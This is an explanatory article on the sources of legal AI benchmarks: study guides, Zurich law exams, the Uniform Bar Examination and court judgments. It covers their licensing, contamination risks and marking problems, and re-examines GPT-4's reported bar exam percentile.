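# Textbooks, bar exams, statutes and judgments as sources for legal AI benchmarks

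## What legal benchmarks are made from

A legal benchmark is a fixed set of legal questions, with a rule for scoring the answers, that researchers use to compare artificial intelligence (AI) models. Most of these are large language models, which learn from large amounts of text, called training data, to predict how a passage continues and can therefore write an answer to almost any question. People who build or buy legal software often treat a benchmark score as a sign of how well a model would handle legal work. How reliable that sign is depends heavily on where the questions came from. Most benchmark builders turn existing text into questions, using sources such as law-school casebooks, old bar exams, tax codes and court judgments.

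### Items, answer keys and scores

*Knowing the Form, Not the Function* (2026) tests language models on four-option questions from Taiwan's 2022 and 2025 bar exams. The researchers collected 240 questions, dropped two with defects, and recorded the correct option and the governing statutory provision for each of the remaining 238. They took the answer key from two commercial solution manuals and checked it against Taiwan's official database of laws.

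Scoring a model on a set like this is mostly automatic. A program sends the model a prompt containing the instructions and the question, sometimes with a few solved examples first, and compares the reply with the key. *LegalBench* (Guha, Nyarko and colleagues, 2023) gave models between zero and eight solved examples per task and, on classification questions, accepted only replies that matched the key exactly. A model's accuracy is the share of items it gets right.

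Accuracy means little without the chance level, the score expected from blind guessing. On four-option questions it is 25%. Someone guessing at all 238 Taiwanese items would expect about 60 right answers and would usually score between 19% and 31%. On yes/no questions the chance level is 50%. It is much lower on some questions in the new American bar examination, where candidates must pick two options out of six and a guesser has a one in fifteen chance of finding the right pair.

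Unbalanced answer keys cause another problem. If the answer to 90 out of 100 items is "no", a model that always answers "no" is 90% accurate. Guha and colleagues therefore used balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on the "yes" items and the accuracy on the "no" items, which gives such a model 50%. This mattered in practice, because one small model, Incite-Base, gave the same answer to every item on nine of their tasks.

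The marker of a written answer may be a lawyer or, increasingly, another language model. Either may use a rubric, which is a list of criteria that a good answer should meet.

### Four kinds of source text

Four kinds of text supply most legal items. An invented example of each:

- **Textbooks and law-school exams.** An Ohio resident brings a $100,000 state-law claim in federal court against one defendant from Ohio and another from Texas; does the court have diversity jurisdiction (the power to hear disputes between citizens of different states)?
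- **Bar examinations**, the tests that candidates must pass to practise law. A homeowner agrees by word of mouth to sell her house and then changes her mind; which of four statements about the buyer's rights is correct?
- **Statutes.** A provision grants a tax credit for each child who is under seventeen on the last day of the year; Ben's daughter turned seventeen in March, so can he claim the credit for her?
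- **Judgments.** Here is a passage in which a court relies on an earlier case; which of several candidate sentences states the holding of that earlier case, the legal proposition that it established?

Many legal benchmarks combine several kinds of source. COLIEE, a long-running competition that *LLMs4All* (2025) reviews, uses statutes, Canadian cases and Japanese bar questions.

Benchmark builders use these texts because the alternative is to pay lawyers. Guha and colleagues cite CUAD, a project in which experts labelled the clauses of commercial contracts. CUAD estimated the cost of a set of 500 contracts at $2 million, or $4,000 each. By Guha and colleagues' account, anyone assembling a large legal dataset has needed either that sort of money or a "natural" source of labels, meaning answers already written down for another purpose. Exams and judgments are natural sources, because professors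 or boards of examiners have fixed the answers to exam questions and courts announce their decisions. Statutes fit less well, because a legislature supplies an authoritative rule but no particular case to apply it to, so the builder must invent the facts and work out the answer. This is quick when the provision depends on dates and sums, but slower when it depends on a word like "reasonable".

### Who owns the texts

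In the United States, nobody can hold copyright in the law. In *Georgia et al. v. Public.Resource.Org, Inc* (2020), the U.S. Supreme Court held by five votes to four that this also applied to the annotations in Georgia's official code, the notes beneath each section that summarise court decisions and list articles. Georgia had claimed copyright in the annotations but not the statutes. The majority's test depends on who wrote a text. Judges and legislators cannot be "authors" under the Copyright Act of anything they write as part of their official duties, whether or not it has the force of law. The doctrine goes back to 1834, when the Court refused one of its own reporters a copyright in the Justices' opinions. A separate provision keeps the work of all federal officers and employees out of copyright. *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (2026), a study built on Supreme Court opinions,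 relies on that provision.

This freedom does not extend to material that private writers add. In September 2026 the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, held in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc* (2026) that copyright protects the headnotes in Westlaw, Thomson Reuters' legal research service. Headnotes are short statements of the points of law in a case, written by Thomson Reuters' editors. The court also held that ROSS Intelligence, a startup, had not made fair use of them when it trained a rival search engine on questions that its contractors had copied from them. The opinions themselves were free, and ROSS had about ten million. A headnote is a ready-made answer to the question of what a court decided, but benchmark builders who want that answer for free have to extract it from the opinion.

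Textbooks and bar questions are normally entirely private property. *2026 NextGen UBE Study Aid and Sourcebook Licensing Information* (2026) sets out the terms of the National Conference of Bar Examiners (NCBE), the nonprofit that produces the Uniform Bar Examination. A licence starts at $2,500, with royalties of $15 or $20 per participant for each set of questions. The licensee must keep online material behind a password, may not alter it, and may not use AI tools to "enhance or manipulate" it without further permission. These terms suit a company that coaches candidates, but they are hard to reconcile with a benchmark, which researchers usually post in full so that others can repeat the test. Scholars get little special treatment. NCBE's *Research and Data Requests* page lists requests for copyright-protected questions among those it is less likely to approve, and its *Website Terms of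 Use* forbid copying or adapting even the sample questions without permission.

### Realism and scale

Realism is how closely an item resembles work that lawyers or courts do. Scale is how many items a source can supply for a given amount of expert labour. Benchmarks that gain in one often lose in the other. *PLawBench* (2026), a Chinese benchmark, includes a table that classifies benchmarks by whether their questions come from books or from legal practice. LEXam, which comes entirely from books, has 4,800 questions. PRBench has 500 on law and PLawBench has 850, all from practice. LawBench, which mixes the two, has more than 90,000. However, the table also lists LegalReasoner as having 58,000 questions, all from practice, so realistic material is not necessarily scarce. PRBench and PLawBench, the two smallest sets, are also the only ones in the table with detailed rubrics, which suggests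 that much of the labour goes into deciding what a good answer to a realistic question looks like.

Builders can also make a large benchmark by reusing existing datasets. LexGLUE has about 235,000 examples drawn from seven such datasets, according to *Evaluation of Large Language Models in Legal Applications* (2026).

An answer key limits realism because it requires questions with one right answer. Guha and colleagues restricted LegalBench to such questions and acknowledged that it cannot test problems on which reasonable lawyers differ. *Promises and pitfalls of artificial intelligence for legal applications* (2024), by Sayash Kapoor, Peter Henderson and Arvind Narayanan, argues more broadly that the legal tasks whose automation would change the profession most tend to be the hardest to mark. Drafting a court filing is one such task, because no single draft is correct. Sorting requests for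 help by area of law is easier to mark, since lawyers mostly agree on the label. Ready-made answers therefore mostly cover the less consequential parts of legal work.

### Three ways to a right answer without the skill

Contamination is the presence of a benchmark's items, answers or source texts in a model's training data. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) compares it to an exam on which two students both score 92%, though one had seen the answer key. The score alone cannot distinguish them, and the paper adds that examiners usually cannot check what a language model has read. Contamination comes in two forms. A related fault, outcome leakage, does not depend on training data.

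Suppose a state court decided *Marsh v. Dell Orchards* in 2021. Marsh picked fruit for Dell, fell from a ladder and claimed workers' compensation, which covers employees but not independent contractors. Dell paid him by the basket, but it set his hours and owned the ladder. The court held that Marsh was an employee. A benchmark builder turns the case into a question that gives these facts and asks whether the picker was an employee, with "yes" as the correct answer.

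**Item exposure.** If a builder posts a benchmark on a public website, a crawler can copy the page and a developer can train a model on the copy. The model is then tested on questions it has already trained on. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge et al., 2021) separates cases in which the training data contains only the question from cases in which it also contains the answer. When the answer is included, the model can retrieve it. Exposure to the question alone does less damage, but still gives the model practice on the exact wording. Builders can prevent both by keeping the items private.

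**Source exposure.** Even if a builder keeps every test item private, the judgment behind an item is in public case databases, and the model may have trained on it. The model can then match the facts in the item to a dispute whose outcome it has stored. In *NLP Evaluation in trouble*, Sainz, Campos and colleagues (2023) call the general problem "raw text contamination", with Wikipedia as the usual source. Angulo and colleagues call the problem endemic to law and a few other expert fields, where the correct answer has to be on the public record before anyone can build a test from it. Builders can instead write items that draw on several sources at once, or use only judgments later than the model's training cutoff, the date its training data ends.

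A model's prior exposure to a source does not always spoil a test. If the item asked what the court held in *Marsh*, knowledge of the judgment would be what the test was meant to measure, just as it would be for a lawyer. Angulo and colleagues therefore count prior access as contamination only when it lets a model reach the score by means other than the claimed ability, so the same training text can contaminate one item but not another.

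**Outcome leakage** occurs when a question's wording gives away the answer. For example, a builder might copy the facts straight from a judgment, so that the passage begins "Dell, having failed to insure its employee against falls..." A model that had never seen the case or the benchmark could answer correctly from the word "failed" alone. Cleaning the training data would not fix this, so the question has to be rewritten. Kapoor and colleagues also call this fault contamination, since the model has access to the answer either way, but the difference in remedy is a good reason to keep the terms separate.

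### Recalling a rule and applying it

Whether exposure to a source matters thus depends on the skill an item calls for. The most useful division is between rule recall, which is knowing what the law says, and rule application, which is working out what a given rule implies for given facts. Guha and colleagues illustrate both with an imaginary company, BusinessMart, which sells mostly in Texas, has its headquarters in California and runs a factory in Florida. A federal court needs to know its "principal place of business". Recalling the rule means knowing that the Supreme Court, in a 2010 case, defined this as the place where a company's senior officers direct its activities. Applying the rule means concluding that the answer is California, because the chief executive and the board work there.

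American law schools teach this sequence as IRAC: issue, rule, application, conclusion. Guha and colleagues took four categories of legal reasoning from it and added two for skills that fall outside it:

- **Issue-spotting** is deciding whether a set of facts raises a particular legal question, for example whether a post on a legal-advice forum concerns welfare benefits.
- **Rule-recall** is stating the correct rule for a jurisdiction, or saying whether a supposed rule exists there.
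- **Rule-application** is explaining how a rule bears on the facts, with the inferences spelled out.
- **Rule-conclusion** is giving the legal outcome under a stated rule, with no explanation.
- **Interpretation** is reading a legal text to extract or classify something, such as whether a contract clause lets one party audit the other's books.
- **Rhetorical-understanding** is recognising what a piece of legal argument does, such as whether a sentence in a judgment defines a term.

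In LegalBench, rule-application and rule-conclusion use the same items and differ only in what the model must write and how its answer is graded. Nearly three-quarters of the tasks fall under interpretation, so an average over all tasks would mostly measure how well a model reads contracts and similar documents.

OpenAI's GPT-4, the strongest model that Guha and colleagues tested in 2023, averaged 59.2 out of 100 on rule-recall tasks and 89.9 on rule-conclusion tasks. The two sets of tasks differ in more than the skill involved, so the gap doesn't cleanly measure the difference in skill, but it is consistent with GPT-4 being much better at applying a rule it was given than at recalling one.

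A model can also reach the right answer through bad reasoning. In one item, Sophia, from Nebraska, sues Ava, from Washington, for $34,000, and the model must say whether a federal court has diversity jurisdiction. The correct answer is no, because the claim must exceed $75,000. GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, answered "no" and gave the low sum as a reason. But it also wrote that the parties were not from different states for the purposes of the rule, because they were "both from different states". A law-trained marker counted that explanation as wrong, though the response would have received full marks under an answer key that records only "no".

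## Questions from textbooks and law-school examinations

Textbooks and law-school exams need less conversion than other sources, because a teacher has already invented the facts, asked the question and decided on the answer. One dataset built from such material uses a single American study guide under a restrictive licence, and another uses 340 exams from a Swiss university that anyone may reuse.

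### A study guide as a dataset

*The Glannon Guide to Civil Procedure*, by Joseph Glannon of Suffolk University, teaches American law students the rules for conducting lawsuits. Each topic has a short introduction to a point of law, then a multiple-choice question with three to five options, then Glannon's explanation of why each option is right or wrong. In *The Legal Argument Reasoning Task in Civil Procedure*, Bongard, Held and Habernal (2022) describe how they turned the guide into test items.

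They first needed permission from Glannon and the publisher, Aspen Publishing, who agreed to let researchers use the questions for non-commercial experiments in language processing for three years from July 2022. Anyone who wanted the set had to write to Habernal, could not pass it on and had to delete it after the experiments. The stated aim is to improve legal language models and "show their current incapability of reasoning".

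A program then used the regular layout of the book's 25 chapters to separate introductions, questions, options and analyses. Bongard and colleagues did two further steps by hand. They read each analysis to find the correct option, because the guide has no separate list of answers, and they split each analysis by option, because nothing in the text reliably marked the boundaries.

In the last step, Bongard and colleagues split each multiple-choice question into pairs, each containing the question and one option to be judged correct or incorrect. An option like "none of the answers are correct" makes no sense alone, so they dropped these. Where an option stated that two others were both right, they deleted it and marked those two as correct. This produced 918 pairs. Glannon puts harder questions at the end of each chapter, so the team used the first 80% of a chapter's questions for training,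 the next 10% for tuning and the last 10% for the test set, which has 91 pairs.

### Applying a rule that the item supplies

One of the book's questions concerns a claim that a plaintiff adds to an existing lawsuit. In July 2006, a week before a three-year time limit expires, Carson sues Herrera in federal court, alleging that Herrera broke a contract to design a computer system for Carson's shop. In July 2007 he asks to add a claim under the state's Consumer Protection Act, based on the same dispute. That Act has a two-year time limit. The options, in short, are:

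1. The new claim is in time as long as the judge allows the amendment.
2. The new claim "relates back" to the date of the original filing, so it is in time.
3. The new claim is too late, because it does not relate back.
4. The new claim is too late even if it relates back.

Under Rule 15 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a court can treat a claim from the same dispute as if the plaintiff had filed it with the original complaint. Carson's new claim qualifies, so option 3 reaches the right result for the wrong reason. But this only moves the claim's filing date back to July 2006, almost three years after the time limits started to run. The two-year limit had expired about a year before that, so option 4 is correct. A student who remembers the rule but doesn't check the dates will choose option 2.

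The introductions further reduce the need for recall. In another of the book's questions, Yasuda sues Boyle in an Oregon state court. Boyle moves the case to federal court (known as removal), then objects that the court has no authority over her. One answer option is that Boyle can still object after removal, but that her objection will fail because federal courts have wider authority over defendants than state courts do. Glannon explains in the introduction that a defendant can still object after removal and that a federal court's authority over defendants is generally the same as that of the state's own courts. A model can reject the option by comparing it with the passage, without prior knowledge of civil procedure.

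Bongard and colleagues tested BERT and Legal-BERT, small older language models that classify text but cannot write answers, with and without the introductions. They scored the models by macro-F1, which runs from 0 to 100 and averages performance over the "correct" and "incorrect" classes so that the more common class does not dominate. Only 18 of the 91 test pairs contain a correct answer, so a model that rejects every answer is 80.2% accurate but has a macro-F1 of just 44.5. Both models scored 44.5 after training without the introductions. With the introductions, Legal-BERT reached 65.7 on the best of 15 runs, but it still accepted all four options in Carson's case, even though options 2 and 3 contradict each other.

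The team also looked for outcome leakage by using Sentence-BERT, a model that converts sentences into lists of numbers to compare their meanings, to test whether correct answers stood out from wrong ones. In the training questions they hardly did. In the test set, guessing from these similarities beat the expected 24.5% by 9.88 percentage points. But the test set contains only about twenty distinct questions, so the excess is about two extra right guesses, which could easily be luck. The test set is too small to establish or rule out a modest leak, or to distinguish between two models of similar ability.

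SemEval, an annual series of language-processing competitions, used the questions for Task 5 of its 2024 round. That version had 848 pairs, 98 of them for testing, and the test data left out Glannon's analyses. Sabzevari, Rostamkhani and Eetemadi (2024) report in *eagerlearners at SemEval2024 Task 5* that their team came 17th out of 21. They later tried three chatbots on the test pairs. Microsoft's Copilot got a macro-F1 of 64, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 got 59 and Google's Gemini got 44. They attribute Copilot's lead to its internet access, which makes its score harder to interpret because it may have found the relevant law, or even the question, online.

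### Right answers with faulty steps

In *Investigating the Shortcomings of LLMs in Step-by-Step Legal Reasoning*, Mishra, Pathiraja and colleagues (2025) restored the multiple-choice format, with 175 questions, and asked five models to reason in steps before choosing an option. The models received Glannon's introductions, so they did not have to recall the rules.

Human markers first checked 120 answers, from four of the models on the same 30 questions, and classified the errors in each step as misinterpretations of the law or the facts, irrelevant material, or invented facts. GPT-4o, one of the five models, then marked all 875 answers in the same way. Mishra and colleagues report each model's accuracy and a stricter score that also requires every step to be free of error.

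| Model | Right choice, 175 questions | Right choice and every step sound (GPT-4o as marker) | Right choice, 30 questions | Right choice and every step sound (human markers) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 37.1% | 13.1% | 8 | 4 |
| Llama-3-8B | 45.1% | 13.7% | 13 | 8 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 41.7% | 21.7% | 10 | 7 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 72.5% | 41.7% | 18 | 15 |
| GPT-4o | 73.7% | 44.5% | not marked | not marked |

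According to the automatic marking, about four in ten of GPT-4o's correct answers across the dataset contained a faulty step. Misinterpretation was by far the most common fault. The Sophia and Ava example shows the same pattern.

However, the automatic marker, GPT-4o, was probably too strict. Human markers found faults in the reasoning behind 15 of the 49 right answers they read (31%), while GPT-4o found faults behind 54% of the same four models' right answers on the full set. This is partly because GPT-4o flagged between 6% and 14% of the steps that human markers considered sound. When GPT-4o answered the questions itself, its answers averaged between five and six steps. If a marker wrongly flags one sound step in ten, a faultless answer of that length has only a 53% to 59% chance of having no steps flagged.

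One example in the paper looks like such a false alarm. Marla is in Denver for a two-year course and might stay afterwards. The question is whether her legal home is now Colorado or still Montana. The answer is Colorado, because she lives there and has no definite plan to leave. A model chose Colorado, but the marker faulted it for describing Marla's intentions as "somewhat ambiguous". Mishra and colleagues themselves call her plans ambiguous when they present the question.

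Models do sometimes reach right answers through wrong reasoning, but the human estimate of how often, about three in ten, seems better than the automatic one. It comes from 30 questions and older models. The best of these models, GPT-4-turbo, had faulty steps behind only 3 of its 18 right answers.

Mishra and colleagues also tried describing the common errors to the models in advance, which raised accuracy by at most 4 points. Llama-3-8B's score differed by more than that between two of their experiments that used the same kind of prompt, at 45.1% in one and 53.7% in the other. All five models in the table date from 2024 or earlier, so the scores are weak evidence of how current models would do.

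### LEXam: exams from Zurich

A university's exam archive can supply far more material than a single book. For *LEXAM*, Fan, Ni and colleagues (2025) collected 340 exams that the University of Zurich's law faculty set for 116 courses between 2016 and 2023. They downloaded the exams from the faculty's public website with the dean's approval. Most of the questions are in German and most concern Swiss law, though the courses also include international sales law, US business law and Roman legal history. The English questions come from other exams and are not translations.

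The 2,841 open questions in LEXam require a written answer. Each comes with a model answer by the professor, about 250 words long on average, and guidance on the expected approach, such as spotting the issue, recalling the rule or applying it. Glannon provides more explanation than this. *How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?* (2026) reused the English questions but left its explanation field empty for them, because LEXam has reference answers but no step-by-step reasoning.

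The poster page for *LEXam* at the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations gives 4,886 questions, while the abstract by Fan, Ni and colleagues (2026) in the conference proceedings gives 7,537. Both totals include the same 2,841 open questions. The rest are multiple-choice questions, 2,045 in the older count and 4,696 in the newer one. The exams themselves contained only 398 multiple-choice and 363 true/false questions. Fan and colleagues split these into individual statements and had a program recombine them into new questions, so the total can grow without new exams.

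Each recombined item lists two to five statements and asks which are correct, with combinations of statements as the options. For example, an item might have three statements, of which the first and third are true, and the options "first and third", "second only", "first and second" and "none". A candidate who knows only that the second statement is false can rule out two options and guess between the other two.

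Fan and colleagues took 385 questions with five statements each and varied only the number of answer options. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of the seven models tested, fell from 68.6% with four options to 51.6% with eight, 45.2% with sixteen and 35.6% with thirty-two. They interpret the drop as a warning about guessing and unreliable cues, but partial knowledge would also produce it. Five statements have 32 possible combinations of true and false, so with 32 options a model must judge all five correctly to find the answer. A model that judged each statement correctly 81% of the time, with independent mistakes, would get about 35% of these questions right. With four options, the same model could score much higher because it could eliminate wrong answers without judging every statement correctly.

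That experiment also shows how easily a mixed collection can mislead. With 32 options, Gemini scored 49.6% on the English questions and 27.6% on the German ones. All 137 English questions came from one course, an introduction to Swiss law, while the German questions came from specialised courses such as tax law, so the scores don't separate the effect of language from that of difficulty.

The newest published results are for multiple-choice questions with 16 options, where blind guessing would score 6.25%. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 52.5%, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 52.4% and Alibaba's Qwen3.5-plus scored 43.8%. On the four-option questions, GPT-5 led with 62.7%. For comparison, Fan and colleagues gave 30 four-option questions on Swiss law to a bachelor's student, who scored 60%, and a jurist with doctoral-level training, who scored 80%. They conclude that people with advanced training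 still outperform the models on these questions, but they tested only one jurist on 30 questions, so the jurist's true level could be between about 63% and 90%.

### Marking the open answers

Open questions are closer to legal work than multiple-choice questions, but they take much longer to mark. Three Swiss-trained lawyers from the project each took about ten hours to mark 50 answers. At that speed, one lawyer would need about 500 hours to mark one model's answers to the 2,541 open questions in the test set. Fan and colleagues therefore had language models do the marking. Two legally trained members of the team drafted a marking prompt, and the team revised it until both were satisfied. They ran the prompt on GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-32B. Each answer receives the lowest of the three marks, which limits a model's tendency to overrate answers from its own family.

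Fan and colleagues checked the models against the three lawyers on the 50 answers the lawyers had marked from 0 to 10. For each lawyer, they compared that lawyer's mark and the models' mark with the average of the other two lawyers' marks. The models' mark was closer to that average than the lawyer's on 36, 34 and 37 of the 50 answers for the three lawyers respectively, so by this standard the models can replace a human marker.

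The standard is not very demanding, though, because the lawyers' marks differed from each other by almost two points out of ten on average. Fan and colleagues calculated that a marker that gave every answer 3 out of 10, without reading it, would have matched or beaten the third lawyer about half the time. The model markers did so around 71% of the time, which is clearly better, but the test leaves plenty of room for error on individual answers.

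Marks also depend on which models do the marking. GPT-5 has the highest average on the open questions, 70.2 out of 100, followed by Gemini 2.5 Pro with 67.4. Each of the three markers alone would have given GPT-5 between 76 and 78, and GPT-4o's marks alone would have put Gemini first, with 82.2 to GPT-5's 78.1. A difference of a few points at the top of this ranking is therefore weak evidence that one model is better than another.

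The score of 70.2 is not comparable to a student's grade either. Fan and colleagues found that the marking system agreed less well with their own judgment when they tried it on human answers. Students write briefly and under time pressure, whereas the prompt was designed for the long answers that models produce. The lawyers' instructions also based marks on how much of the professor's model solution an answer reproduced. An answer lost no marks for sound additional points, but one that reached a defensible conclusion by another route would earn few.

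### How far these questions resemble legal work

Teachers write facts so that one point of law decides the question. The question about Carson includes the dates, both time limits and the link between the two claims. A lawyer whose client wanted to add a claim would have to find those facts in the file and notice that a time limit mattered. Both datasets also give the model hints about the relevant law. Glannon's introductions discuss the rule at issue, and Fan and colleagues name the course in their prompts. Mishra and colleagues point out that real disputes also change as new information emerges during litigation, which a fixed question cannot reproduce.

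The teacher's explanation makes up for some of this because, unlike a bare answer key, it lets a marker check whether a model understood why an answer is right. But explanations go out of date. The Zurich exams are three to ten years old, and Fan and colleagues warn that some of the law may have changed since. If it has, a model that answers from current law could be marked wrong.

Size is a harder problem, because one book or course contains few questions. Mishra and colleagues' version of the study guide has 175. Even in LEXam, a third of the main four-option set (544 of 1,660 questions) comes from the introduction to Swiss law. Anyone who wants more questions needs another author's permission or another university's cooperation. Fan and colleagues are working with university partners in the United States, Germany, mainland China, Hong Kong and Israel, among others.

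### Licences and exposure

The two licences have opposite effects on contamination. Bongard and colleagues' terms keep the prepared dataset off the public web, away from crawlers, but make it hard for others to repeat an experiment. The three-year period ended in mid-2025. LEXam has a Creative Commons licence that lets anyone copy and adapt it with attribution, so researchers can check its results, but developers can also train on it.

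A dataset's licence does not keep the book it draws on out of training data. Developers have trained models on pirated copies of books, and Glannon's guide is a commercial title that many students own. Exposure would be especially damaging here because a study guide prints each question with its options, correct answer and explanation, and the dataset copies them word for word. A model trained on the guide would therefore have trained on the test questions themselves. By contrast, a benchmark builder has to write new questions about a court judgment, so training on the judgment alone does not expose a model to them. Research papers add a little more exposure, since Bongard and colleagues reprint both Carson's and Yasuda's questions with their answers.

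LEXam's questions and model answers were on a public website before the dataset existed. Models score lower on exams from 2019 onwards than on earlier ones, possibly because older exams have had more time to spread. But Fan and colleagues note that the mix of courses changes from year to year and that later exams may be harder, so the lower scores don't prove that models had seen the older exams in training. Recombining the statements partly protects the multiple-choice questions, because most of the resulting sets of options never appeared in an exam. Models could still have learned from the published answers which statements are true.

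## Questions from bar examinations

A public authority sets the pass mark for a bar examination, and tens of thousands of people try to reach it every year, whereas a professor's marks have no fixed meaning outside their own course. When OpenAI announced in 2023 that GPT-4 had passed a bar examination with a score near the top 10% of candidates, the news set off speculation that AI would soon replace lawyers.

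### The Uniform Bar Examination

OpenAI's claim concerned the Uniform Bar Examination (UBE), which NCBE coordinates. As The Bar Examiner's *The Uniform Bar Examination (UBE)* explains, it has three parts:

- **The Multistate Bar Examination (MBE)** counts for 50%. Candidates answer 200 multiple-choice questions in six hours, on seven subjects that include contracts, torts and evidence.
- **The Multistate Essay Examination (MEE)** counts for 30%. Candidates write six half-hour essays on invented disputes.
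- **The Multistate Performance Test (MPT)** counts for 20%. Candidates have three hours for two tasks, such as a memorandum or a letter to a client. Each comes with a file of documents about the case and a small library of statutes and decisions.

NCBE scores the multiple-choice half. Each jurisdiction marks its own candidates' written answers, and NCBE converts those marks to the MBE's scale so that the two halves have about the same average and spread. The maximum total score is 400. According to The Bar Examiner, 41 jurisdictions used the exam in 2025, and each sets its own pass mark. NCBE's *UBE Minimum Scores* lists 260 for Alabama and Minnesota, 266 for New York and 270 for Texas and Massachusetts.

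Whether a candidate passes the bar exam depends only on the total score. In Texas, a candidate who scores 180 out of 200 on the multiple-choice half can pass with 90 on the written half, while a typical first-time candidate scores about 144 on the written half. A language model that is very good at multiple choice can therefore pass with written work far worse than a typical candidate's.

### Why benchmark builders use bar questions

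Bar exams come with human scores for comparison. NCBE (2026) reports that 44,472 people took the MBE in July 2026, with an average scaled score of 140.7, and it adjusts scores for differences in difficulty so that results from different years are comparable. Without human scores, a reader can't tell whether a lawyer would have scored 60% or 95% on a set of contract questions where a model scored 72%. The benchmark's builder has to recruit lawyers to find out, and may manage to recruit only one or two, as Fan and colleagues did for LEXam.

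Researchers were testing software on bar exam questions before chatbots became common. In *Passing a USA National Bar Exam* (2016), Fawei, Wyner and Pan argued that a program able to pass the bar would arguably have acquired key parts of a lawyer's reasoning. They paired each of 100 MBE questions with each of its four options, then used software to judge whether one passage followed from the other. The software was good at rejecting wrong options but poor at recognising right ones.

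Later datasets are larger. MMLU (Hendrycks and colleagues, 2021), a general-knowledge benchmark, has 1,534 test questions in its "professional law" category, about a ninth of the total. Students gathered MMLU's questions from free websites, and the law questions largely follow the MBE's format. Developers have reported MMLU scores for most new models, so these are probably the bar questions that models have answered most often. Models score lower on them when researchers reword the questions. In China, Zhong and colleagues (2020) built JEC-QA from 26,365 questions in the style of the national judicial examination. The best systems of the time scored about 28%, compared with 64% for people without legal training and 81% for people with it.

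Two other datasets add a search step. In COLIEE's Japanese bar task, a system receives a statement from the exam and must find the relevant articles of the Civil Code and say whether the statement follows from them. The organisers use the newest exam each year, which provides roughly a hundred new statements. Bar Exam QA, by Zheng, Guha and colleagues (2025), links American bar questions to passages of law that support the answer, so it can test search tools as well as models.

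Search has helped little so far, at least with one small model. Wizwand's leaderboard *Legal Question Answering on Bar Exam QA* lists OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini at 49.7% without search and 50.2% with the best search tool. In a separate test, the model answered 328 of about 594 questions correctly, while a system that searched the web first answered 332. Either the tools missed the useful passages or the model couldn't apply them.

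All these datasets leave out the essays and the performance test. *A Llama walks into the 'Bar'* (2025), a study that trained a small model on MBE questions, explains that it used only the MBE because a program can check a single correct option, whereas essays would need many hours of expert marking.

Leaving out the written part of a bar exam makes comparisons between models and humans less fair. Brazil's bar exam starts with 80 multiple-choice questions and a pass mark of 50%. In *LegalScore* (2025), nearly all of the 14 models would have passed this stage in each of the last ten exams, and even GPT-3.5 failed only one. *LegalScore* compares this with a human pass rate of about 15%, but that rate is for the whole exam, including a written stage that the models did not take.

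### GPT-4 and the 90th percentile

When OpenAI launched GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, the model had already scored 298 on a simulated UBE, with 158 on the multiple-choice half and 140 on the written half. OpenAI put this at around the 90th percentile and described its percentile estimates as conservative. Researchers at Casetext, a legal software company, and Stanford's CodeX centre ran the simulation, which Katz, Bommarito and colleagues described in *GPT-4 Passes the Bar Exam*.

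Martinez (2024), in *Re-Evaluating GPT-4's Bar Exam Performance*, tried to find out where GPT-4's reported percentile came from. NCBE publishes no percentiles for the UBE, and none of the sources OpenAI cited for its score distributions mentions the exam. The best clue was a footnote in an early draft by Katz and colleagues, which referred to a chart available online. Illinois used to publish such charts for its own similar exam, and in the February 2019 chart a score of 300 is at the 90th percentile.

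February is a poor month for the comparison because most February candidates failed the exam in July, and repeat candidates score much lower. GPT-4's score falls at about the 68th percentile on an Illinois chart for July. Even in July, about 23% of candidates are repeaters, who score 16 points below first-timers on the MBE. Martinez therefore estimated where GPT-4 would stand among first-time candidates only, and then among those who passed.

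He assumed that scores follow a bell curve. First-timers average 143.8 on the MBE, and because NCBE scales the written half to match, he doubled this to get an average total of 287.6. He estimated the standard deviation from New York's pass mark and the share of candidates who fall below it. On a bell curve, that share corresponds to a number of standard deviations between the average and the pass mark, and dividing the distance in points by that number gives one standard deviation. The table shows GPT-4's percentile against each group.

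| Comparison group | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Written parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois, February | 90 | 95 | 69 |
| Illinois, July | 68 | 86 | 48 |
| First-time candidates, July (estimate) | 62 | 79 | 42 |
| Candidates who passed (estimate) | 45 or 48 | 69 | 15 |

The paper puts GPT-4's overall percentile in the last group at 48 in its abstract and 45 in its results. The 45 fits the method better. If 298 points is the 62nd percentile and the average is 287.6, one standard deviation is about 34 points, and about 30% of first-timers score below 270. GPT-4 then outscores 32 of the remaining 70 in every hundred, or about 46%.

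The written figure for that group is probably a few points too low. To approximate people who had passed, Martinez removed everyone with a written score below 135. But candidates pass on their total score, so some lawyers scored lower than that on the written half and made up the difference on the multiple-choice half. GPT-4 would still have ranked well below the average lawyer on the written half.

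The written score of 140 is also uncertain. The Bar Examiner's *What Is the UBE?* describes how UBE states train their markers and calibrate them to common standards. Markers get a detailed guide to each question and first mark 30 anonymous practice essays until their marks agree. Katz and colleagues instead had lawyers on their own team compare GPT-4's essays with "representative good answers", which Maryland publishes without their marks. Those lawyers knew that GPT-4 had written the essays, although independent lawyers later marked samples without knowing the source and gave marks at least as high. Martinez calculated that if the true written score were nine points lower, GPT-4 would fall from the 42nd to the 24th percentile of first-time takers on the written half.

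Martinez replicated the multiple-choice score, with the model averaging 75.6% correct over 50 runs against the original 75.7%. But the score varied with the prompt, from 70.9% with a bare request to answer the question to 79.5% with worked examples. Among candidates who had passed, that difference moves the model from the 48th percentile to the 82nd on the same questions, so a model's percentile means little unless the prompt is reported too.

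None of this overturns the claim that GPT-4 passed. With 158 on the multiple-choice half, it needed only 112 on the written half to reach 270, and even a harsh marker would probably have given it that. The error was in the ranking, which placed GPT-4 near the top of the profession when its result was near the middle of newly qualified lawyers.

### Multiple-choice scores since 2023

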